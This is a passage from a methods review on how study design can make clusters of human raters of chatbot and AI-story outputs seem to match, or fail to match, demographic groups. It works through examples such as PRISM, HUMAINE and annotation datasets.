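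The analyst should tabulate clusters against batches before looking at any group labels, to find the problem. As a control, the analyst can swap ratings at random among the people who rated the same item, then refit the model. This removes each rater's own preferences but leaves the assignment of items intact. In the example, the ARI would still be 0.64, so preferences can't be the cause. With existing data, the analyst can compare groups within batches and restrict the shuffles to within batches too. In a new study, the researcher can assign the items at random.

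### Raters who write their own prompts

When raters write their own prompts, they also choose which items they rate. Kirk and colleagues sorted PRISM's opening prompts into 22 topics and found that some topics were more common in some groups than in others. Women and non-binary people discussed gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, older people discussed elections and travel more than younger people did, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region did.

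Topic also affects which chatbot people prefer. Zephyr-7b, a small open model, ranked highly in conversations about controversial subjects but not in unguided ones, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. A cluster of raters who seem to like Zephyr could therefore be a cluster of people who raise controversial subjects.

To reduce this problem, Kirk and colleagues compared models on a subset of 1,246 people with equal numbers of unguided, values-guided and controversy-guided conversations. This balances the types of conversation but not the topics within each type. The imbalance in topics may be modest, since 84% of the neighbourhoods of near-identical prompts were at least as demographically mixed as a random draw. But the 273 neighbourhoods averaged only 3.8 prompts each, so only about 13% of the 8,011 opening prompts had a near match from another rater.

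In 40 cases, different people happened to score the same response to the same prompt. Their scores differed by an average of 35 points out of 100. When one person scored two identical responses, the average difference was 6 points, although most of those duplicates appeared side by side, which makes consistency easier. This is decent evidence that raters disagree even when they score the same response. The data aren't enough to cluster raters, because 26 of the 40 cases had only two raters and many were greetings.

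An analyst can check how much self-chosen items matter by trying to predict raters' group labels from their prompts alone. If the prompts predict the labels well, any match between the clusters and the groups needs checking within topics. The better remedy is to have everyone rate some common items as well as their own conversations.

### Language, platform and recruitment

Raters who work in different languages judge different texts, even when the prompts are translations of each other. If a chatbot writes worse Spanish than English, Mexican raters may seem harder to please than British ones. PRISM avoids this problem by using only English, which limits it to English speakers. Belay and colleagues avoid it by clustering annotators separately for each language, but this can't show whether the same types exist in several languages. Having bilingual raters judge both versions can show how much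 of a difference between groups comes from the texts.

Other conditions of a study can vary between groups in the same way.

| Condition | How it can produce a match | Prevention |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Each group comes from a site with its own tasks and customs | Recruit every group through every platform |
| Pay | The group with lower pay hurries and judges by length or position | Offer comparable pay and compare completion times |
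| Instructions | One group's wording stresses safety and another's stresses usefulness | Randomise any variation in wording within each group |
| Date | News or a model update changes the responses between waves | Recruit all groups in parallel |

Recruitment date was mixed up with education in Community Alignment, and with the conversations people rated in the safety study by Homan and colleagues.

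The way a dataset's responses were generated can also create apparent alignment. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) analysed how paired responses differ in seven preference datasets. PRISM and Community Alignment both asked raters to start a conversation guided by their values. But PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment had one model write responses that reflected diverse values, so they differed more in content. Raters can only express preferences about ways the responses differ, so clusters of raters pooled from both datasets could reflect which dataset people were in. Those clusters would then overlap with country, because the datasets recruited from different sets of countries.

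Movva and colleagues also found opposite preferences about refusals in data from two sources. On LMArena, a public site where people compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered a response's win rate by 31 points. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, engaging with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered the win rate by 14 points. The raters may have had different values, but they also faced different prompts, so we can't tell from this comparison which explains the difference.

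### Readers of AI and human stories

In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) tried to explain why some studies find that readers prefer AI-written stories and others find the reverse. They pooled 101 readers from five datasets. For each reader, they trained a model to predict which of two stories the reader scored higher, using 17 text features such as sentence length, readability and variation in sentiment. They then clustered the readers by how much each feature contributed to the predictions.

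General readers mostly fell into one cluster and literary experts into the other, although the models had no information about expertise. Marco and colleagues conclude that the two groups value different things. But they came from different datasets, so differences between the datasets could also have produced the split.

| Dataset | Readers | Texts | Writers compared | Scoring | Main cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
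| SLM | 68 business students | Film synopses, about 80 words | Average writers, one small model | 7-point scales | General |
| HANNA | 10 crowdworkers | Stories from short prompts | Average writers, ten story generators | 5-point scales | General |
| CONFEDERACY | 10 writing students | Stories from one prompt, 250–1,200 words | Writing students, 12 language models | 10-point scales | Split |
| PRONVSPROMPT | 6 critics | Film synopses, about 600 words | One acclaimed novelist, GPT-4 | 7-point scales | Expert |
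| TTCW | 7 critics and writers | Stories, 1,000–2,400 words | *New Yorker* authors, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude | 14 yes/no questions | Expert |

No dataset includes both general readers and experts. The two groups also judged writing of different quality. Both expert panels compared professional fiction with text from large commercial models, while both general panels compared average writers' work with text from smaller or older systems.

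Marco and colleagues rescaled each reader's scores to run from 0 to 1. This does little to make the datasets comparable, because the models learn only which of two stories scored higher, and rescaling doesn't change that order. Rescaling also doesn't remove differences between the texts, which matter more here because a feature can help predict a reader's choices only if it varies between the stories that person read.

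In PRONVSPROMPT, the novelist's texts had an average sentiment of 0.05 and a topic entropy (a measure of thematic variety) of 0.88, compared with 0.78 and 0.57 for GPT-4. A critic who preferred the novelist purely for his humour would therefore seem to care about sentiment and themes. In SLM, topic entropy was nearly the same for human and AI synopses (0.69 and 0.64), but the AI's sentences were more complex. These differences between the texts could by themselves explain why the expert cluster's profile emphasizes themes and sentiment, while the general cluster's emphasizes sentence complexity.

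The shortness of the texts adds to the problem. An 80-word synopsis with 25 words per sentence has about three sentences, which leaves little room for themes or rhythm to develop. Some features also seem unreliable on these texts. Lexical diversity, one of the features that supposedly distinguish general readers, has published averages of −646 and −239 in SLM, but it can't be negative because it is a number of words divided by a count.

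Readers also rated texts under different conditions. Marco and colleagues describe the evaluations as blind, but they report in their summary of SLM that some of its readers saw who had written each text and others saw every text labelled as AI. Revealing that a text was by an AI lowered its ratings. In PRONVSPROMPT, three critics read only Spanish texts, while three others compared the novelist's Spanish with GPT-4's English. GPT-4 did better in English on most dimensions, so the two panels could have appeared to differ in their taste for AI writing even if they had the same taste.

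The best evidence for the expertise explanation is that the readers of SLM and PRONVSPROMPT fell into different clusters, even though both datasets contain film synopses scored on 7-point scales. Neither format nor scoring alone can therefore explain the result. But if nearly all of each dataset's readers fall into one cluster, the effective sample is four datasets rather than 91 readers. Two of the six ways to label two of the four datasets "expert" match the clusters, so a permutation test on datasets gives a p-value of 1/3.

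The ten writing students in CONFEDERACY fell into both clusters, which Marco and colleagues interpret as a sign of intermediate tastes. This could also be noise, because each student read only 13 stories, which give at most 78 pairs, compared with 7,140 for a critic who read 120.

Marco and colleagues acknowledge that their data are observational and that the distinction between experts and non-experts depends on the dataset. The safest conclusion is that the features that predicted readers' choices differed between the five studies, and that expertise is one possible reason. The clearest test would be to have critics and general readers score the same stories.

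### Labels that leak into the clusters

Leakage occurs when the clustering uses information about group membership that comes from something other than the ratings. The most direct source is a rater embedding, the list of numbers that represents a person in a model. If the embedding includes age and country, the clusters will tend to match age and country, whatever the raters prefer.

The text raters write can also reveal their group, in a less obvious way. One PRISM rater asked for help with Thai cooking and mentioned living in Estonia. A language model asked to describe this person's values could easily mention Estonia too, and clusters built from many such descriptions would match raters' countries even if the model had used none of the ratings.

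Sorensen and colleagues avoided most of this by matching raters to value profiles using only the raters' answers. But a language model wrote the candidate profiles, and it had presumably learned which opinions tend to go together in American politics. One of the OpinionQA profiles included "Economically Conservative, but Populist on Trade". The candidate profiles may therefore describe familiar political camps more often than divisions that have no name.

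It would be easy to check whether the clusters match ideology only because the language model knows about politics. The average person answered 73 of the 77 questions in the OpinionQA data, so an ordinary mixture model could cluster people by their answers without reading any text. If those clusters also matched ideology, the language model's knowledge of politics could not be the reason. The DICES result is already reassuring, because the language-model method produced clusters there that matched no demographic attribute.

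A general test for leakage is to replace every rating with a coin flip, keep all the other inputs, and repeat the analysis. Any overlap above chance must then come from something other than preferences. The remedy is to remove attributes and identifying text from the input, or to cluster on the ratings alone.

### Items and raters selected by group

Keeping only the items on which groups disagree can create apparent alignment if the same raters' answers are used both to select the items and to form the clusters. Suppose 50 voters from each of two parties answer 500 pairs by tossing a coin, and a researcher keeps the 20 pairs with the largest gaps between the parties. Those gaps will average about 24 percentage points by chance, or roughly 62% against 38%. On these 20 pairs, counting how often a person chose the answer more common in each party would identify that person's party about 87%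 of the time. A clustering could therefore match the parties closely even though the answers were random and reflected no preferences.

Using different people to select the items removes this kind of luck, but the match still depends on which items are selected. In the earlier tone and politics example, keeping only the political pairs would make the clusters match party, and keeping only the tone pairs would make them unrelated to it. Both results would be accurate for the items used, but neither would show how well preferences in general match party. PRISM has a milder version of this problem because it asked each rater for two conversations about values, two about controversial subjects and two about anything. Comparing the match between clusters and rater groups in guided and unguided conversations would show how much it depends on the prompting.

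The remedy is to define a pool of items that represents what the study is about, then draw from it at random. A researcher who deliberately oversamples divisive items should also report the overlap for a random sample.

Recruiting raters from the extremes of an attribute also inflates the overlap between clusters and rater groups. Suppose people are spread evenly along a left–right scale from 0 to 10, and the share of type 1 rises steadily from 20% at one end to 80% at the other. Splitting everyone at the midpoint gives halves that are 35% and 65% type 1, and V is 0.30. If the study recruits only people below 1 or above 9, the shares are 23% and 77%, and V rises to 0.54. The larger figure is correct for the people recruited but overstates how closely the clusters match the left–right split in the population. A gap in the middle of the sample's range is the warning sign. Recruiting raters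 from the middle solves the problem. If that is too expensive, the study should describe its result as a contrast between extremes.

### Scale use that looks like preference

Groups can also differ in how they use a rating scale. Suppose raters in one country score three responses 90, 80 and 70, while raters in another score the same responses 60, 50 and 40. Clustering the raw scores will separate the countries perfectly, even though everyone ranks the responses in the same order. If the match between clusters and countries disappears when the analyst converts scores to rankings or subtracts each rater's average, it came from how high or low each group scores overall. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that PRISM's slider scores are less comparable between people than rankings are.

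Sometimes a difference in rating level reflects a real difference of opinion, for example when one group considers more content harmful. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) offers a way to examine this. It plots how often each demographic group used each point on a safety scale from 0 to 4, then calculates each group's precision and recall at every score, using expert judgements as the reference. If one group scores everything a point higher than another but orders the conversations the same way, its curves will have the same shape as the other group's, shifted by one point.

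That still doesn't show whether the group gives higher scores out of habit or has a stricter view of harm. Including some plainly harmless items helps, because a group that also gives those a high harm score is probably using the scale differently.

### A design that prevents false matches

The most reliable protection is to have every rater judge a common set of items, chosen without regard to how the groups answer. Differences in which other items raters were assigned then can't affect clusters based on the common items. Common items also make it possible to compare raters who otherwise saw different items. Suppose two batches share no items, and each has some raters who prefer blunt responses and some who prefer diplomatic ones. A model with separate parameters for every item can cluster the blunt raters from one batch with the diplomatic raters from the other and fit the data just as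 well as a model that pairs them correctly. A few common items about tone would rule out the wrong pairing.

A common set is rarely large enough to cover every item of interest, so researchers should assign the remaining items at random, separately within each known group. Each item then gets a similar mix of raters. Drawing a fresh selection for each rater is safer than using a few fixed batches, because even when 200 raters are split at random into two batches, Cramér's V between batch and group is typically about 0.07.

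The analyst then clusters on differences from the item mean,

$$d_{ij}=y_{ij}-\bar y_j,$$

where $y_{ij}$ is rater $i$'s score for item $j$ and $\bar y_j$ is the item's average over its raters. This removes differences in how good the items are. It works properly only when the items have a similar mix of raters. Suppose group A really does score everything one point higher than group B, but the batches split 90/10 as before. Most of group A's leniency then goes into the mean for batch 1, and the average gap between the groups shrinks from 1 point to 0.36. Subtracting item means therefore can't substitute for random assignment. If scale use is also a concern, the analyst can subtract each rater's average difference as well, and should report the results both ways.

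The analyst should not see the group labels until the clusters are final. A colleague keeps the label file while the analyst removes careless raters, chooses the number of clusters and saves each rater's cluster assignment. The analyst then receives the labels and computes the overlap measure chosen in advance. An analyst who sees the labels earlier can easily, without intending to, keep adjusting the model until a cluster resembles a known group.

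The last step is to repeat the study with the same raters on new items drawn by the same rule. Allowing for noise, most raters should fall into the same clusters as before, and the clusters should overlap with the known groups to a similar degree. In the coin-tossing example, new pairs would expose the error because the old clusters would no longer predict anyone's answers. New items would not expose a fault that the repeat shares with the original study, such as recruiting each group through a different platform. Testing for that requires new raters, with every group recruited through the same platforms.

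## How a study's design can create apparent misalignment

Clusters can also fail to match known groups whose preferences really do differ. This often happens because raters vary even more in something else, such as strictness, and the model separates them by that instead.

### When strictness hides the groups

Suppose 200 raters, 100 from group A and 100 from group B, say whether each of 40 chatbot responses is harmful. Half of each group is strict and half is lenient. On 37 of the responses, strict raters say yes 70% of the time and lenient raters 30%, regardless of group. On the other three, everyone in group A says yes and everyone in group B says no.

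A two-cluster model will split these raters by strictness because that reduces the total log loss more than splitting them by group. Knowing whether a rater is strict lowers the log loss from 0.693 to 0.611 on each of the 37 ordinary responses, a total of 3.0 nats per rater. Knowing the rater's group lowers it from 0.693 to 0 on each of the three divisive responses, a total of 2.1 nats. Each cluster therefore contains 50 people from each group, and the adjusted Rand index (ARI) between clusters and groups is about 0.

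With four clusters, the same data give a different table:

| | Cluster 1 (strict) | Cluster 2 (strict) | Cluster 3 (lenient) | Cluster 4 (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Group B | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

Each cluster now contains only one group, so homogeneity is 1. But each group is still split across two clusters, which limits completeness and the ARI to 0.50. An analyst who stopped at two clusters would report no match, and one who used four but looked only at the ARI would report a moderate match.

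The result also depends on how many of the study's responses divide the groups. If five of the 40 did, instead of three, the group split would save 3.5 nats per rater and the strictness split 2.9. Two clusters would then match the groups exactly. Swapping two responses would move the ARI from about 0 to 1, with no change in anyone's preferences.

Rules for choosing the number of clusters can help, but they can still miss the groups. Under a common one, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), an extra parameter must raise the log-likelihood by at least half the logarithm of the number of raters. For 200 raters and 40 yes-or-no items, each extra cluster adds 41 parameters, so it must raise the log-likelihood by about 109 nats. BIC would choose four clusters in the example, but with only two divisive responses it would choose two and miss the groups.

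Researchers who use latent profile analysis, a clustering method for numeric measures, call these two kinds of difference level and shape. *Who does singlehood best?*, which looks for types of single people, describes level differences as profiles rising or falling together on every measure, and shape differences as the measures varying independently. Strictness is a level difference, while disagreement about which responses are harmful is a shape difference, which is usually what people mean when they ask whether groups have different preferences.

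Subtracting each rater's average removes most of the difference in overall strictness. In the example, the gap between strict and lenient raters on the ordinary responses falls from 0.40 to 0.03, while the groups remain about 0.9 apart on the divisive ones. Two clusters would then match the groups. The original split by strictness wasn't wrong, and a developer may care about it more than about the groups if strict raters really do have a lower tolerance for harm. But it can't show whether the groups differ on particular responses.

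Real raters don't always fall into neat groups. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) distinguishes a general response style, how readily a person applies several emotion labels to one text, from a more local habit of merging or separating particular neighbouring emotions. Its clearest contrast between two annotators plausibly reflects both, so the paper treats that contrast as only suggestive evidence of the local habit.

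Coding decisions can also create a false level difference. The same study distinguishes between a negative judgement, an explicit statement that the annotator couldn't judge, and no response. If an analyst records "unclear" as "no", a rater who is often unsure will look lenient and be clustered with raters who judged the same items harmless.

### Clusters ordered by how often raters say yes

The sexism study by Mohammadi and colleagues resembles the two-cluster solution above. Its English clusters differ mainly in how often their members called a tweet sexist:

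| Cluster | Raters | Average share of yes answers | Average agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 0.22 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 224 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 49 | 0.64 | 0.72 |

The third input to the clustering, label entropy, adds little because it can be calculated from the share of yes answers. A rater who says yes 20% of the time has the same entropy as one who says yes 80% of the time. As Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge, the clustering effectively has two dimensions, and neither records which tweets a rater objected to.

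Suppose one rater considers crude jokes sexist but not condescending compliments, and another thinks the opposite. If both label 44% of tweets sexist and agree with the majority on 87%, the algorithm can't tell them apart. Men and women could differ in this way and the clusters wouldn't show it. The study's low Cramér's V for gender therefore shows only that men and women were about equally strict. This is narrower than its claim that demographics have negligible predictive power over labelling behaviour. Mohammadi and colleagues also cite earlier work in which demographic attributes explained roughly 8% of the variance in sexism annotations, which isn't obviously negligible, though the figure comes from a different analysis.

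Small changes to the inputs can produce different clusters. When the researchers removed the share of yes answers from the inputs and kept the number of clusters at three, the new English clusters resembled the old ones (ARI 0.71), but the new Spanish clusters barely did (0.14). A comparison with gender or age in the Spanish data would depend heavily on which summary figures the analyst chose.

Mohammadi and colleagues had a good reason for leaving content out, since clustering on it could just recover the groups of six who labelled the same tweets. To avoid this, one could compare each rater's answers on one kind of tweet, such as jokes, with those of the other five people who saw the same tweets. With about 57 tweets per rater, the comparison would be noisy, but it would at least be about what people find sexist.

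### Labels that miss the dividing line

Clusters can appear misaligned with rater groups because the group labels are too coarse. Suppose 100 raters are under 40, 60 are aged 40 to 59, and 40 are 60 or older. Raters aged 60 or older are type 2, and the rest are type 1. Even if the clusters match these types perfectly, comparing them with the age bands "under 40" and "40 and over" gives a V of 0.50 and an ARI of 0.16. Moving the boundary to 60 raises both to 1.

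Age bands often come from a recruitment plan or census table and weren't chosen with preferences in mind. The study should record age in years so that the analyst can plot raters' average probability of belonging to each cluster against age before choosing bands. If the analyst picks the boundary that gives the best overlap between age bands and clusters, the permutation test has to repeat that search in every shuffle.

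Sometimes a dataset doesn't record the attribute that separates the clusters. Maurer and colleagues list what four datasets of judgements about offensive or hateful language recorded about their raters. Only age and gender appear in all four. One dataset recorded moral values, two others recorded political views, and POPQUORN, the source of the 262-person offensiveness study discussed earlier, recorded neither. If the POPQUORN raters fell into two clusters along political lines, comparing those clusters with every recorded attribute could still show almost no correspondence.

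*That is Unacceptable* shows why the kind of label matters. It compared its moral clusters with annotator attributes and singled out the annotator's role as a stakeholder as the one with interesting patterns. The smaller cluster had only 16 people, so these patterns are tentative, but a study that recorded only gender and age could not have detected them.

Testing attributes one at a time can also hide a match. Suppose younger women and older men prefer blunt responses, while younger men and older women prefer diplomatic ones, with 50 people in each combination. Each cluster is then half young and half female, so V is 0 for both age and gender, but 1 for the four combinations. Such perfect cancellation must be rare, but the earlier results for White men and White women in the chatbot safety data show that partial cancellation happens.

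A study that tests every combination of rater attributes soon has too few raters in each. Five attributes with two values each produce 32 combinations, or about six people per combination in a study of 200. By the chance formula, those 32 labels would appear to remove about 11% of the uncertainty about which of two clusters a rater belongs to, even if they were unrelated to the clusters. Naming two or three combinations in advance and recruiting enough people for each is better.

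### Small groups in large clusters

A group that makes up a tenth of the raters may not get its own cluster, however distinctive its preferences are. Suppose 200 raters answer 40 yes-or-no items, and one group answers two of them the opposite way from everyone else. If the group has 100 members, a separate cluster improves the fit by about 139 nats, more than the 109 needed to justify it under BIC. If the group has 20 members, the improvement is only about 65 nats, so the extra cluster is not selected. Fitting noise in the other items would add roughly 20 nats in each case, too little to change either result.

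The 20 raters then join whichever cluster best fits their other answers. If the other 180 split evenly by tone and all 20 happen to prefer blunt responses, the clusters contain 110 and 90 people, and the ARI between clusters and groups is 0.00. Forcing a third cluster could isolate these 20 raters, but the ARI would still be only 0.27, as in the earlier table with an isolated small group.

About 75% of the 348 raters in the sexism data identified as White, so every other ethnic group was small. A null result for ethnicity is therefore weaker evidence than one would expect from that many raters. The simplest remedy is to recruit equal numbers from each group, then weight the ratings if the study also needs population totals. If recruitment is over, the analyst can still compare a small group's ratings directly with everyone else's.

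### Continuous variation cut into clusters

Every clustering method divides raters into clusters, even if their tastes vary smoothly and no types exist. Higashi tested for this in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, using ten public datasets with about 20,000 raters. The model used a few numbers, estimated from some of a person's judgements, to predict the rest. One version let people differ only in how much weight they gave each shared preference. Another also let some people reverse a preference, such as by valuing abstract art where most people value figurative art.

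When 553 people rated artworks, the version with reversals predicted their ratings better. The weights spread continuously around a single peak, rather than showing a separate minority who like abstract art. The average weight was only 0.62 standard deviations from zero, so the tail of the distribution crossed zero and 28% of raters had weights with the opposite sign from the average.

Higashi checked this interpretation with simulated raters. When the simulated raters' weights varied continuously, allowing reversals raised the correlation between predicted and actual ratings by 0.032, compared with 0.021 in the real data. When 10% of the raters were a distinct group with reversed tastes, the gain was only 0.005. This is good evidence for a continuum on these artworks. However, the tail was much smaller among 129 students in Japan and China who rated some of the same works, so its size depended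 on who took part.

A two-cluster model of these raters would still produce an "abstract" cluster and a "figurative" one. Splitting a continuous taste in two loses only a modest amount of information. If two equally large groups differ by half a standard deviation in taste, the correlation between group and taste is 0.24, and splitting taste at its midpoint gives a Cramér's V of 0.20. But because there is no gap between the clusters, the boundary could shift when the model is refit. A shift of 0.3 standard deviations would move about 12% of raters to the other cluster.

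The loss can be total when tastes vary in several directions. In one of the photograph datasets, the strongest direction accounted for only 40% of the differences between raters, and Higashi put the effective number of directions at 3.9. Two clusters would capture mostly the strongest direction and discard the others, along with any group differences in them. In this dataset, raters whose tastes opposed the majority's tended to be older (a correlation of −0.22 with year of birth). An analyst could easily miss an association that weak after assigning each rater to one of two clusters.

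In most of the comparisons, however, even the continuous description contained little information about recorded groups. In one dataset, 2,501 people rated the attractiveness of 102 faces. The numbers estimated from 40 of a person's ratings were a good predictor of how much that person preferred male to female faces (R² = 0.71). But a classifier that used the same numbers to sort people into four groups by gender and sexual orientation had a mean per-group accuracy of 0.33, compared with 0.25 by chance.

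Higashi's explanation is that the two largest groups, women attracted to men and men attracted to women, had similar levels of preference for male faces. The main difference between raters therefore didn't separate these two groups. This can't be the whole explanation, because a classifier that confused only those two groups with each other could still reach 0.75, so it must also have had trouble identifying the smaller groups. Cutting a continuum into clusters didn't cause this mismatch, since the analysis never formed any clusters.

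### HUMAINE

HUMAINE is an ongoing study of chatbot preferences in the United States and Britain, and its two main publications seem to contradict each other about demographics. Each participant chooses a topic and sends the same messages to two unnamed chatbots. They then pick the better one, or declare a tie, both overall and on task performance, communication style, fluidity of interaction, and trust and safety.

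In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) studied 23,404 participants and 28 models and found that age was the main demographic divide in their preferences. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's model Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 or over. In Britain it fell from second to tenth.

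Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, which covers 51 models and 23,707 people with data to June 2026, concludes that demographics explain almost nothing about how people differ. Cramér's V between demographics and what it calls judgement styles was about 0.05. Adding latent preference classes did not improve predictions of which response a person would choose, and accuracy stayed at about 66%.

The apparent misalignment arises partly because the judgement styles don't record which chatbot won. For each of 48,864 votes with an overall winner, Prolific noted whether the four specific judgements agreed with the overall choice, went against it, or were ties.

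| Style | Share of votes | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep | About 42% | The specific judgements favour the overall winner, with at most one tie |
| Focus | About 41% | Some favour the overall winner and the rest are ties |
| Flip | About 17% | At least one favours the other chatbot |

A 25-year-old who prefers Magistral on all four dimensions and a 60-year-old who prefers Gemini on all four have the same decision style, a sweep. If every young participant voted like the first and every older one like the second, V between age and style would be 0, even though age would perfectly predict which model people preferred. The published V of 0.05 is therefore evidence about how people decide, and can't support Prolific's broader statement that demographics barely affect what people prefer.

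Age had a small effect on how people decide. Petrova and colleagues found that the rate of ties on task performance was 32% among participants aged 18 to 34 and 39% among those aged 55 or over. In two equal groups, that gap gives a V of about 0.07, so the low V in the later report is roughly what we would expect from the earlier data.

The failure of the latent class models is more relevant, because they did concern which response people chose. But most participants gave so little data that a mixture model could hardly have assigned them to types even if clear types existed, so the failure doesn't mean much. Only 9,681 people made two or more comparisons, and only 2,386 made five or more. Participants also chose their own topics, and the 51 models being compared make 1,275 possible pairs, so two people rarely judged the same thing.

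The conversations probably also contained few divisive items, so disagreements over values between political groups had little chance to appear. In the earlier data, 71.5% of conversations were requests for information, and 65% of judgements about trust and safety were ties. Petrova and colleagues suggest that either the models were similarly safe or open-ended conversations rarely tested safety.

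Prolific reports that the share of votes a model wins differs by 25 to 40 percentage points between styles, far more than between demographic groups. This comparison favours the styles, because the analyst derives each style from the same answers as the vote. Someone whose preference rested on communication style alone was likely to choose the more personable chatbot. Prolific acknowledges that a style describes a judgement and doesn't predict it.

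The other part of the explanation is that a group difference too small to help much in predicting one person's vote can show clearly in an average over thousands. Suppose a model wins 52% of its comparisons among younger people and 48% among older people. Guessing a vote from the person's age will be right only 52% of the time, and age explains 0.16% of the variance in votes. But with 5,000 votes from each age group, the gap is about four times its standard error. If neighbouring models on the leaderboard are one percentage point apart, this model will rank about four places higher among younger people than among older people. Prolific gives the same explanation for its finding that the DeepSeek models rank three to four places higher in the US than in Britain, while Claude Opus models do the reverse.

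When two groups' preferences differ only slightly, clustering can't separate them accurately without many comparisons per person. Even if age completely determined a person's type, 100 comparisons per person with a 52/48 preference would leave about a third of raters in the wrong cluster, and Cramér's V between age and cluster could not exceed about 0.31. HUMAINE participants made only about two comparisons each.

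The rankings by group also have weaknesses. Petrova and colleagues recruited 22 demographic groups and collected between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons in each, or about 130 to 190 per model. A raw win rate would therefore have a standard error of around four percentage points, enough to move a model in the middle of the ranking several places. Their statistical model reduces this noise by pooling data across groups, but it shrinks the estimates for small groups more than those for large ones. Age is split into only three groups, while ethnicity and politics are split into more, generally smaller ones, so pooling could explain some of age's larger average shift. Recomputing that shift with shuffled age labels would show how much of the 2.8 places is noise.

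The same model can't detect combinations of attributes. It gives each chatbot one adjustment per attribute and adds them up:

$$\Delta u=u^{\text{age}}+u^{\text{ethnicity}}+u^{\text{politics}}.$$

If young Democrats and older Republicans liked a chatbot more than average, and young Republicans and older Democrats liked it less by the same amount, the adjustments for age and politics would both be zero.

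Both publications come from Prolific, which sells access to research participants and recruited those in the study. It also publishes accounts of research that used its pool, such as *How the University of Bristol benchmarked LLM emotional intelligence with human data* (Banks, 2025). The finding that rankings vary with age supports the case for paying for balanced samples. The later finding helps Prolific less because it makes demographic quotas look less informative, though Prolific's proposed solution is to collect psychological profiles from the same participants. Petrova and colleagues released their dataset, so others can check the age result. Prolific doesn't release the conversations behind the later analysis, partly to stop developers from training models on them.

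### Checks for a false mismatch

An analyst who finds little overlap can run several checks before concluding that the groups and clusters are unrelated.

| Check | Sign that the design hid a match |
|---|---|
| Compare the clusters item by item | One cluster gives higher scores on nearly every item |
| Subtract each rater's average and cluster again | Overlap rises |
| Add clusters one at a time | Homogeneity rises well above its value under shuffled labels |
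| Use finer labels and a few combinations named in advance | Overlap rises by more than chance allows |
| Replace the clusters with a continuous score | The score differs between groups |
| Test the labels directly on the ratings | The groups differ on particular items |

In the 200-rater example, homogeneity goes from 0 to 1 between two and four clusters, while shuffled labels would give about 0.01 with four.

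A mismatch is more credible if none of these signs appears, assignment error is low, and the method recovers a difference planted between the same groups. The DICES clusters come fairly close to this standard because each rater judged hundreds of conversations and direct tests on related data found few group differences. However, the clusters may reflect how strict the raters were.

Each check also adds a chance of finding a match by luck. The analyst can guard against this by splitting the raters into two halves at the start, trying every check on the first half, and testing only the most promising result on the second. If subtracting rater averages reveals a link with age in the first half, the same procedure should reveal it in the second.

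New data would help HUMAINE more than further analysis. Prolific plans to show the same people the same comparisons twice, to measure how much of the unexplained third of choices comes from people answering inconsistently. If several hundred participants of different ages judged the same 50 pairs of responses, researchers could also group the participants by the responses they chose and compare those groups with age.
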